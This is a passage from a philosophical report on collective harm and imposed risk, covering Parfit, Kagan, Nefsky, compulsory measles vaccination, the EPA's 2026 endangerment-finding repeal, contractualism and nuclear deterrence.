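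The reply to the stove owner is that each stove does $2,000 of harm to save its owner $500. The harm looks trivial only because so many people share it. It is harder to say what is wrong with an act when none of its victims can feel any effect.

### Harmless torturers and a Sunday drive

The English philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, attached to a machine with a switch. Each torturer turns the switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

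Parfit thought the torturers still acted wrongly, and he offered two explanations. One is that a change in pain can be bad for a victim even if it is too small to notice. The other is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

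The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubted that this kind of reasoning covers ordinary pollution. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagined taking a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive for fun. He argued that the drive harms nobody, because climate change would be no less severe if he stayed at home. He compared it to pouring a quart of water into a river about to flood from heavy rain. He tested many moral principles that might forbid the drive and found none he could defend. He still thought governments had a duty to limit emissions and citizens should press them to do it.

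Sinnott-Armstrong also considered a person who helps push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside. Three people would be enough and five are already pushing, so the sixth makes no difference. He thought the sixth was still to blame, partly because that person intends harm, whereas a Sunday driver does not. But intention cannot be the whole explanation, because a torturer who pressed the button only for the wages would still be to blame.

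### Expected harm

Sinnott-Armstrong may be right that a particular drive changes nothing, but the driver cannot know that in advance. Shelly Kagan of Yale argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that people should judge such acts by their expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that contributions do nothing until the thousandth, which makes 1,000 people ill, and that the next thousand work the same way. Someone who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the illnesses:

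expected harm = 1/1,000 × 1,000 illnesses = 1 illness.

On average, then, the contribution is as bad as one that is certain to make one person ill. Kagan's own example was a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2012) that this reasoning depends on a probability that the contributor may have no right to assume. In the same example, different information leads to very different answers:

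| What the contributor knows | Chance of triggering the harm | Expected illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the count | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| The trigger is one of the next 100 contributions | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| The trigger is almost certainly far away | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |

On Kagan's view, a person in the last row has almost no reason to refrain from contributing, although everyone's contributions together do as much harm as before.

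Kagan also denied that a case like the harmless torturers' is possible. He argued that if a victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, some turn of the switch must change the report, and that turn does the harm. Nefsky was not persuaded that such a turn must make the victim feel worse, since two neighboring shades of paint can look identical to someone who calls one red and the other orange. She argued in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help cause an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

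Nefsky's point about probabilities is weaker for smoke than for chickens, because reviewers have found no threshold for harm from fine particles across the range they studied. In a city where 1 microgram causes about 77 deaths a year, a plant that adds a hundredth of a microgram causes about 0.8 deaths a year on average. Each additional ton of carbon dioxide also causes roughly the same warming. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) uses the EPA's 2023 estimates to put the damage from one year of American vehicle emissions at $415 billion, or about $255 a ton. A 50-mile drive in a car that gets 15 miles to the gallon emits about 30 kilograms, which does about $7.50 of damage, mostly to strangers.

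This puts a price on the drive but does not show that it is wrong. Someone who would gladly pay $20 for the afternoon gains more than other people lose, though those people get none of the pleasure.

### Taking part in a collective harm

In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination*, Jason Brennan (2016) defended compulsory vaccination by appealing to the clean hands principle, under which one must not take part in a group activity that imposes unjust harm or risk, even if one's own share is negligible. He addressed libertarians, the people least likely to accept compulsion. They generally hold that the state may use force only to stop people from wrongly harming others, and that governments must follow the same moral rules as individuals, so they reject any defense of compulsory vaccination that rests on the common good.

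Brennan's best-known example is a firing squad. Ten sharpshooters are about to kill an innocent child. Their bullets will strike at the same moment, and any one of them would be fatal. They invite a passer-by to fire an eleventh shot. Brennan thinks it would be wrong to accept, although the child will die anyway, and that other people could use force to prevent the extra shot. Parfit's definition leads to a similar conclusion, since all eleven would have to hold their fire to save the child. For libertarians who resist the principle, Brennan adds a fascist party that commits its abuses in teams. For example, several censors shut down a website simultaneously, so that no single censor's act is necessary. A libertarian who blames only people whose own acts change the outcome could not blame any of them.

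Justin Bernstein, in *The Case Against Libertarian Arguments for Compulsory Vaccination* (2017), examined two other libertarian defenses of compulsion and argued that they either fail to justify it or justify too much. For instance, a ban on every act that might hurt someone would stop people from refusing vaccines, but also from driving. Bernstein thought Brennan's argument was a promising response to these faults, but objected to how it separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. Brennan borrows a test from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considers a risk acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The test allows ordinary driving but not planting a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. Bernstein replied that the test relies on people's welfare, which libertarians say the state may not use force to promote. This is a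 serious problem for a libertarian. Anyone who accepts that the state may promote welfare can use Hansson's test, but has simpler reasons to support compulsory vaccination.

Blunden (2018), in *Libertarianism and Collective Action*, objected to the firing squad comparison. Each bullet is enough to kill the child, but one refusal is not enough to cause an outbreak. Libertarians can therefore condemn the eleventh shooter by appealing to what Blunden calls the individual sufficiency principle, a duty not to do anything that is enough by itself to cause harm. That duty does not cover refusing a vaccine. Blunden proposed a closer comparison, in which many people independently enjoy sending harmless bits of code to other people's websites. None of them wants to do damage, but a site that receives enough code may break. If it is wrong to send the next piece at that point, the clean hands principle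 can explain why.

The comparison also limits the principle. A single piece of code sent to a quiet website puts nobody at risk, and Blunden thinks the same is true of a single refusal in a well-vaccinated population. The paper concludes that the state may compel vaccination when coverage approaches the herd immunity threshold. In a shorter summary, *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination*, Blunden makes the argument depend on coverage being below the threshold. The paper adds that compulsion should stop once coverage recovers.

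For measles, however, the risk to other people starts to rise well before coverage falls to the threshold. If R0 is 15 and 100 extra refusals lower coverage in a town of 10,000 people from 98% to 97%, there is about one extra case for every 20 of those refusals each time the virus arrives, and most of these cases are in other families. Between 100% and 99% coverage, the same calculation gives about one extra case for every 150 refusals. One refusal in a well-vaccinated town therefore still adds a small risk, while Blunden's argument depends on it adding none.

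One refusal can also matter a great deal. If the first child in the New York chain of 44 measles cases had been immune, the chain would probably not have happened. The same is true in Blunden's own simplified model, where an unvaccinated person infects another, who infects a third. Neither refusal would have been enough without the other, so vaccinating either of the first two people would have protected the third.

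Expected harm and the clean hands principle differ most clearly where vaccination coverage is very low. In a school where only half the pupils have had the vaccine, an unchecked outbreak would infect more than 99.9% of those who could catch measles. One more refusal could hardly increase the danger to the others, unless that child brought the virus in. The refusing parent is in much the same position as the eleventh shooter. The refusal does little harm to other people on Kagan's reasoning, but the clean hands principle still forbids it. That verdict seems closer to what most people would think of a parent who joined a dangerous practice because it was already widespread.

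Blunden's rule for ending compulsion is harder to accept. In Bauch and Earn's model, vaccination coverage settles below the threshold if self-interested parents are free to choose. A government that repealed its law whenever coverage recovered would probably soon have to bring it back after another outbreak.

Climate change already harms people, so Blunden's condition holds, and almost everyone contributes to it by heating a home or buying food. If every such contribution were wrong, the principle would forbid too much. Brennan could use Hansson's test to exempt some emissions, but not all. A neighbor who also drives benefits from a system that permits driving, whereas a Bangladeshi farmer without a car bears much of the risk for little benefit. It might then be wrong only to emit more than a fair share, so the same Sunday drive could be acceptable for one person and not for another.

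### One more warhead or one more nuclear state

A government with a large arsenal could use the driver's argument to defend building one more warhead. If 4,400 weapons had already fallen on cities, another would hardly change the harvest. In a smaller war, it could matter much more. Based on estimates by Xia and colleagues, if India and Pakistan used 250 bombs of 15 kilotons instead of 100, each additional bomb would leave about 4.5 million more people without food on average. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, each additional bomb that would be used in it would add about 4,500 people a year to the expected number without food.

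This figure depends on the disputed estimates of soot and assumes that the extra bomb does not change the chance of war. If Waltz was right about deterrence, a larger arsenal might make war less likely, and the bomb could then even reduce the expected harm, whereas there is no similar defense of soot from a chimney.

A state that acquires its first nuclear weapons cannot claim that its contribution is small. By the median expert estimates in the survey by Williams and colleagues, an Iranian bomb would raise the chance of a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths before 2045 from 5% to 7.5%, which adds at least 250,000 expected deaths. Such a state could also start a nuclear war by itself, so acquiring the weapons may be wrong under Blunden's individual sufficiency principle alone. The state could reply that nine others already have nuclear weapons. Under the clean hands principle, this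 is no better an excuse than the ten other shooters, but the principle also applies to those nine states.

### The argument in American climate law

In February 2026 the US government used a version of the argument to justify ending its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for emissions from new vehicles that "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In its 2009 endangerment finding, the agency concluded that greenhouse gases met this description. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew that conclusion.

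The agency's main grounds are legal. It argues, for example, that Congress wrote this part of the law to address pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. But it also argues that the standards are futile because their effect on the climate is too small. To support this, it modeled what would happen if every vehicle in the United States, old or new, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the results as a rough allowance for what standards on new vehicles could achieve.

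| Effect | All vehicle emissions eliminated | Half that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warming avoided by 2050 | 0.013°C | 0.007°C |
| Warming avoided by 2100 | 0.037°C | 0.019°C |
| Sea level rise avoided by 2050 | 0.09 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Sea level rise avoided by 2100 | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

The EPA calls all these effects *de minimis*, too small for the law to take into account. It compares them with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature from 2016 to 2025, which is almost four times the largest temperature effect in the table. The agency reasons that emissions do not "contribute" to a danger if eliminating them would not materially reduce it. It adds that imposing trillions of dollars in costs for so little benefit would be unreasonable in any case.

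In 2009 the EPA had reasoned the opposite way. New vehicles of the kinds it regulated would account for about 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, a smaller share than it would usually require before regulating a local pollutant. But it held that contributors to a global problem "must do their part" even when their shares are small, because otherwise each could wait for the others to act.

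The effect would be hard to detect against yearly variation, but it could still be harmful. The 77 deaths from a microgram of fine particles are also hard to detect in a city's yearly count. Columbia Law School, which opposes the repeal, calculates that an extra 0.037°C would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented heat.

The same reasoning could excuse almost any source of emissions. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which supports the repeal, estimates that ending all US carbon dioxide emissions would lower global temperatures by only about 0.05°C, which it notes is also below the measurement error. American vehicles will produce about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2027, more than any country except China, India, Russia and the United States. Twenty-five sources of that size would produce all the world's carbon dioxide emissions, yet the EPA's reasoning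 could be used to treat each one's contribution as nothing. The judges in *Miller v. McDonald*, by contrast, weighed the combined risk from students with religious exemptions.

The EPA has a stronger argument when it asks what the standards would achieve for their cost, since a government can reasonably reject an expensive rule that does little good. But the agency compared the cost of the whole program with a change in average temperature, without estimating how that change would affect people. By Columbia Law School's figures, half of one year's vehicle emissions would do more than $200 billion of damage worldwide, not counting the harm from other pollutants. That estimate depends heavily on how much weight future harm deserves, and new standards would take decades to affect every car on the road. Still, the estimate is large enough that costs in the trillions do not by themselves show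 that the standards are not worth adopting.

The US Supreme Court considered the size of American vehicle emissions in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts was losing coastline to the rising sea and wanted the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA argued that this would do too little about climate change for the state to have standing, the right to bring the case. The court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that American transportation produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that vehicle emissions made a "meaningful contribution" by any standard. He reasoned that a rule could reduce the risk without reversing climate change, and that governments rarely solve enormous problems all at once. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that the connection between new American cars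 and the Massachusetts coast was too speculative, especially when most emissions came from other countries.

The majority also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. But its remarks about the size of a contribution concerned the right to sue, and Columbia Law School accepts that the test for regulation may differ. The EPA argues that the 2007 decision dealt with policy reasons for not regulating, while its own new argument is about the meaning of "contribute".

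The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., must now decide whether the repeal is lawful. Health and environmental groups and 18 young people sued in February, and 24 states and some cities and counties followed in March, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Many of the challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider because it had relied on technical analysis it carried out after public comment closed. In June they gave notice that they would sue over the EPA's failure to respond, which started a 180-day clock, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. The appeals court had not set a schedule for the main arguments by mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a blog post critical of the challengers.

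The government has taken a different position in Boulder, Colorado's lawsuit against oil companies for their part in climate change. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that the EPA, rather than state courts, is the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*). If the government won both disputes, the EPA could not limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles under the 2009 finding, and cities like Boulder could not recover damages from oil companies in state courts.

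## Whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong

Philosophers call a risk, even a large one, a pure risk if it never turns into harm. Suppose doctors at the Utah hospital had not recognized the sick child's measles, and the 11 infants there had gone home untreated but stayed healthy. The infants would have lost nothing, so it is hard to say what their parents could complain about.

Imposing a pure risk, one that never results in harm, is sometimes clearly wrong. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend for fun. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. Almost everyone would condemn the man, but philosophers disagree about why his act is wrong, and their explanations affect which other risks they must condemn.

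### Harm, lost options and unchecked power

One explanation is that the risk itself harmed the sleeper. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes this view, held by the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, who distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". The legal philosopher Stephen Perry disagrees. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air gives a quarter of the men who work there a severe lung disease. In Perry's view, those men have some trait that makes the toxin dangerous to them, and the rest were never going to fall ill, so it doesn't follow that each man runs a 25% risk. People apply the 25% to an individual only because they don't know which group he is in.

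Perry's reasoning is plausible for the factory, but it doesn't excuse the man with the gun, even if the chamber was empty and his friend was never going to die. Perry himself thinks a risk can violate someone's rights without being a harm. People have a strong interest in not being hurt, and therefore a further interest in being secure against injury.

Risks can also cause harm indirectly. Families in Utah kept newborns away from relatives for months because of measles, which was a loss even if the virus never reached them. But Maheshwari (2021) argues in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* that such effects explain only a narrow range of cases. They do not explain the case of the sleeping friend, who felt no fear and took no precautions.

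John Oberdiek, also a legal philosopher, compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path. A walker who happens to miss every trap is unhurt but had fewer safe paths to choose from. Oberdiek thinks that an autonomous life requires a range of acceptable options, and that a person who makes some of them unsafe claims an authority over someone else's life that he doesn't have. On this view, the Portland plant took away the Warren County woman's option of spending her pregnancy safely at home, even if her baby was born healthy. Maria Paola Ferretti's version of the theory focuses on the options themselves. But a landslide can close the same path as a trap without wronging anyone, so it must also matter that a person set the trap.

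Maheshwari and Nyholm put that person's power at the center of their own theory. They borrow from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy. An enslaved man with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Such power is domination when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Risks can create or strengthen domination. In 2018, a self-driving taxi that Google was testing in Chandler, Arizona, nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the "beta test". Arizona had attracted such companies with lax rules, and the law did not require them to consult residents.

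On this theory, the residents would need some control, such as a say in the decision or a way to challenge it. Paying them would not be enough, because the company could still endanger them whenever it liked. People downwind of the Portland plant lacked that control until the federal government stepped in. Countries without nuclear weapons still lack it, so under this theory they have a complaint even if the chance of war is very small.

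The theory works badly for infants. Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that the idea of domination they use applies to relations between adults, and suggest that endangering a baby may be wrong for another reason, such as a failure of care. This is a large exception in the case of measles, where infants are the clearest bystanders. Oberdiek's theory has a similar difficulty, because a baby isn't yet choosing how to live. Probably no single theory covers every case. Steigleder offers a more general principle, that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, but it is then hard to decide which reasons are sufficient.

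### The paralysis problem

A right not to be put at any risk by others would forbid driving, since even a careful driver might kill someone. It would also forbid flying a plane, cooking in an apartment building and leaving home with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Pollution raises the same problem for theories of property that derive from the English philosopher John Locke. On these theories, people own their bodies and land by natural right, and nobody may cross those boundaries without permission. Many who hold this view do not want to regulate business, but smoke crosses boundaries too, as the American philosopher Peter Railton pointed out in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985). A strict Lockean would have to ban almost all pollution, including the smoke from a single stove, unless everyone it reached had agreed. A Lockean could reply that owners must put up with small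 intrusions when the activity is useful enough, but that would mean weighing one person's interests against another's, which natural property rights were supposed to rule out.

A simple repair is to set a threshold, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Any such number looks arbitrary. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a threshold also fits badly with the natural-rights view that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. It is unclear why a tiny risk of a great harm would not violate a right if so small a theft does.

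Small risks also add up. If 1,000 factories each stay just below the one-in-a-million limit, a person exposed to all of them has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000. The reason for a risk matters as well as its size. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person would be wrong even with a gun that had a million chambers, whereas an ambulance driver may impose a larger risk to save a patient. Steigleder's approach partly accounts for this by asking whether a general ban on a kind of risk would restrict people's freedom too much, or a general permission would leave their well-being too exposed. But someone still has to decide how much restriction or exposure is too much. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) concludes that without a good account of the threshold, the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk.

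Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensated anyone they hurt, but he thought this would leave fear uncompensated. If anyone could break your arm and pay for it afterwards, you would worry even if nobody ever did, and no particular attacker would owe you anything for the worry. He therefore thought that a society could ban some risky acts, but should compensate people whom the ban seriously disadvantaged. For example, an epileptic who is banned from driving might never have caused an accident, so those who benefit from the ban owe him something toward his taxi fares.

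Compensation after the event works for a dented car, but it can't help the dead. With fine particles, nobody can tell which deaths the pollution caused, so nobody knows which families to pay. After a large nuclear war, there might be no government left to pay anyone. A polluter could instead pay everyone for the exposure itself. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, each person exposed to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death would get $10 a year. But this forces the trade on any resident who would never have accepted $10.

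Sven Ove Hansson, whose test for acceptable risks Brennan borrowed, starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only when the system as a whole is fair and benefits the person exposed. A pedestrian, for example, faces some danger from drivers but also benefits from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and can drive too. The risks and benefits need not balance between any two people, so drivers don't have to compensate each pedestrian they pass.

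Hansson's repair fits the cases in this report best. A child who must have the measles vaccine takes a tiny risk and is protected in return, both by the vaccine and by other children's immunity. An infant too young for the vaccine gains nothing from other families' freedom to refuse it. New Jersey's residents breathed the smoke while much of the benefit stayed in Pennsylvania. The test is harder to apply when a system does bring benefits, because the result depends on what the system is compared with. Coal power has probably made most people better off than they would be with no electricity, but not better off than they would be with cleaner electricity at a similar price. Unless Hansson's test compares a system with the best practical alternative, it could excuse almost any industry that people depend on.

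### Totals and individuals

Cost-benefit analysis avoids paralysis by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a power company can save each of its 100,000 customers $20 a year by moving its plant upwind of a hamlet of 100 people. The smoke would add 1 in 1,000 to each resident's yearly risk of death, killing one of them every ten years on average. If each death is valued at $10 million, the move costs $1 million a year and saves $2 million, so it passes the test. Yet each resident bears a yearly risk valued at $10,000 so that strangers can save $20 each. Because the customers could afford to compensate the hamlet, the move passes the usual form of cost-benefit analysis even if they never do.

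Contractualism is an attempt to prevent such results. Its best-known defender, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and they can't add their objections together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann because she has the strongest individual claim.

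Contractualists disagree about what counts as an objection when the outcome is uncertain. Some judge a policy *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while others judge it *ex post*, by what happens to the person who ends up worst off. The philosopher Johann Frick devised a set of cases to separate the two approaches. In them, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. The well-being scores below are Rüger's, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10.

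| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | A child's expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but the virus paralyzes one of each child's legs | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health but cannot save 1,000 whose names are already known | 1,000 | 10 for most children, 0 for the 1,000 |

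On the *ex post* approach, the government should choose Vaccine 1. Some children will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. The same reasoning rules out Vaccine 3.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2. If Ann were the only child, anyone who cared about her would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to save her leg. The same is true of every other child, so the government could tell each of them that it had done what was best for that child. It couldn't say this to the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks Vaccine 3 last, although it causes as many deaths as Vaccine 2.

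A law that makes measles vaccination compulsory but exempts children with a known severe allergy follows Frick's reasoning. Without the exemption, those children would be in the position of the 1,000, while the others would face only a remote chance of a bad reaction. Judging by outcomes also supports the law, because a child who dies of measles has a stronger complaint than one who has an allergic reaction that doctors can usually treat.

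The two approaches disagree about driving. Some people will die on the roads every year, and they lose much more than most people would lose from a ban. An *ex post* contractualist therefore seems to have to support banning cars, unless a ban would also cause deaths, for example by stopping ambulances. Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that contractualist principles work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. Frick's approach permits driving because nearly everyone gains more from it than they lose by bearing a small risk of death.

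Rüger thinks that Frick's approach gives too much importance to ignorance. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one weak box, which would kill Zeta, or at the other 25, which would disfigure each of those hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know where Zeta is, both kinds of contractualist tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's approach, you should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should justify letting someone die. Frick's approach lets 25 small injuries outweigh a death, which is the kind of addition that contractualists wanted to avoid.

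This is a serious objection for pollution, because smoke kills people whom nobody can identify. If killing were wrong only when the victims were known, a polluter would have a reason not to find out who was most vulnerable. Frick thinks ignorance is an excuse only when learning more would be too burdensome. Rüger recommends a modified *ex post* approach instead. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes one that counts both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with.

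Frick's calculation also depends on every child facing the same gamble. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* looks at routine activities in which the risks are unequal, so nobody can divide the choice into identical gambles. One example is the power plant upwind of the hamlet. The residents' prospects worsen so that other people can save a little money, and they could object both before and after anyone died.

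### Consent that nobody can collect

Asking everyone for permission would avoid these disputes, but it would give each person a veto, and it would never be finished because new people are always being born. In a city of a million, about 10,000 babies are born each year. An infant can't consent, and a parent's signature would show only that the parent agreed. Many other people would have to evaluate a risk that experts still dispute.

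A vote is easier to hold, but it lets the majority consent to endangering the minority, and people across the border have no vote. Staying in a place doesn't show that someone accepts its risks either. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar point about obedience to governments in 1748. He compared a poor man who can't afford to leave his country to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, whose only way to refuse the captain's authority is to jump into the sea.

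Hypothetical consent is an alternative to actual consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree, and the passer-by in Mill's example may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge because the man doesn't want to fall. In both cases, the rescuer relies on what a particular person probably wants and acts only because there is no time to ask. A mass risk affects millions of people who want different things. Someone who works at a plant and lives nearby may gladly accept smoke that a neighbor with asthma would refuse.

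The usual solution is to ask whether reasonable people would agree to the risk. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Nobody can hold you to a bet because you would have accepted it yesterday. If reasonable people would accept a risk, they must have reasons, such as a fair share of the benefits, and those reasons justify imposing it, rather than the hypothetical agreement.

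Hypothetical consent can help test whether a risk is fair, but it can't do everything that real consent does. A boxer may accept a chance of brain damage that no one could fairly impose on him, because the choice is his. A government that exposes millions of people to a risk can't appeal to such a choice, so it has to show that the terms are good for them.

### Babies on bumpers

Nuclear deterrence is a hard case because its purpose is to prevent the harm it risks. The American theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a Labor Day weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had discovered a baby tied to the front bumper. He wrote that this would be "no way to regulate traffic", however well it worked. It would use innocent lives merely as a means to restrain drivers, as deterrence uses the people of an enemy's cities to restrain their leaders.

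In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer questioned Paul Ramsey's comparison of nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to prevent reckless driving. The babies would be terrified, but people under a nuclear threat lead normal lives and seldom think about it. The drivers would also not set out to kill the babies, whereas a nuclear state prepares to kill civilians on purpose. Walzer suggested that deterrence is more like a police force that threatens to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Such a policy would be wrong even if it worked so well that the police never killed anyone, because they would have committed themselves to murder.

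Steven Lee, an American philosopher, developed the idea that nuclear deterrence is a form of hostage-holding. A hostage-taker threatens one person to control another, whereas the threat of prison is aimed at the would-be criminal, who can stay safe by obeying the law. The hostage hasn't agreed to this, may have done nothing wrong and can't end the danger by behaving differently. By this definition, a child in Moscow or Chicago is a hostage even though nobody has locked her up. Lee's argument doesn't require her to be afraid, so Walzer's point about normal lives doesn't refute it. The argument also fits the theories of Oberdiek and of Maheshwari and Nyholm, because her safety depends on decisions she can't influence.

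Defenders of deterrence have challenged the assumption that it is always wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. People who intend a murder usually want to commit it, but a state that threatens retaliation hopes never to have to carry it out. Gregory Kavka argues in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that such an intention may prevent a terrible crime without hurting anyone. Jeff McMahan also rejects the objection from wrongful intentions in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), though he thinks other moral arguments against deterrence are strong.

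An intention that never leads to action may be harmless, but deterrence also carries a risk. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, describes the paradox that retaliating after an attack would achieve nothing, so an enemy who knows this has no reason to believe the threat. The American strategist Thomas Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", which he thought works because the threatener doesn't wholly control the final decision (Weiner, 2023). The danger of losing control is therefore part of how deterrence works. Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, accepts that deterrence requires some prospect that nuclear weapons will be used and that some risk is unavoidable.

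Walzer reluctantly accepted deterrence. He thought that a state without nuclear weapons could not defend itself against an enemy that had them, and that no country should have to live at another's mercy. Mutual disarmament would be better, but one state can't achieve it alone. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he wrote. This argument is strong for a country that would otherwise face attack or blackmail, but much weaker as a justification to people in countries that neither make the threat nor receive it.

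Lackey (1985), *Immoral Risks*, focuses on those people. Douglas Lackey, an American philosopher, had earlier argued that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If so, deterrence saves lives on average only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely. His 1985 objection is about fairness. Drivers endanger one another, but countries without nuclear weapons can't return the risk, and the nuclear states work hard to keep it that way. In 1985, about a third of the world's people lived in the five countries that Lackey counted as practicing deterrence. Nearly half now live in nuclear-armed states, while more than four billion people live elsewhere.

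Lackey also compared the size of the risks. If drivers in the United States kill 20,000 people a year and a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the country, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He doubted that deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. The superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear event with at least 10 million deaths at about 0.05% a year, which implies one every 2,000 years on average, but their threshold is much lower than the 200 million deaths in Lackey's comparison.

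A defender of deterrence could answer that if it has prevented another world war, other countries have benefited too, and it might pass Hansson's test. But nobody knows how many wars it has prevented. Even if Canadians, for example, were safer on balance, they would have had no say in whether their lives were put at risk, so the complaint about domination would remain.

Another way to defend deterrence is to change the threat. Ramsey believed that a state could deter an attack while aiming only at military targets, because so many civilians would die as a side effect. Walzer replied that a state can't treat those deaths as incidental if its strategy depends on them. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), asks whether any use of nuclear weapons is both morally acceptable and destructive enough to deter. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence only on the condition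 that it was a step toward disarmament.

Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in the debate over proliferation, thinks a more restrained threat could work. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he proposes that the United States aim at an enemy's forces and senior leaders, never retaliate against civilians, and never use a nuclear weapon where a conventional one would do. This would also reduce the danger to other countries, because the soot in the famine models comes from burning cities, but some danger would remain because some military targets are close to cities. Walzer also doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited, because a strike on a military target that destroyed a nearby city would put pressure on the other side to destroy one in return.

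## When liberty may be restricted to protect others

Even if refusing the measles vaccine wrongs other people, a government needs further reasons before it may forbid or punish the refusal. The American ethicist James Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions in *Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (2002) that a public health measure should meet before it overrides a value such as liberty. The measure must be effective, necessary and proportionate, it must restrict people as little as possible, and officials must justify it in public. Childress and colleagues also wanted its burdens to be shared fairly. Mill's harm principle also requires that the conduct endanger other people.

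### Risk, effectiveness and necessity

Measles endangers other people, but tetanus doesn't spread between people, so a school that requires the tetanus vaccine must be acting for the child's own sake. Mill could accept that reason for children but not for adults. Smoke from a coal plant is as real a risk to others as measles, even though nobody can identify its victims.

A vaccination requirement is effective if it raises coverage, especially where coverage is low. In 2016 California ended religious and other belief exemptions from school vaccine requirements. The share of kindergartners with every required vaccine rose from 92.8% the year before the change to 95.6% the year after. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared California with a weighted mix of other states and estimated that the new policy raised measles vaccination coverage by 3.3 percentage points. Belief exemptions fell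 by 2.4 points, but medical exemptions rose by 0.4, probably because some parents found a doctor willing to grant one. Coverage rose by more than exemptions fell, so part of the increase must have another cause. Schools had also become stricter about admitting children who promised to catch up on their vaccines later.
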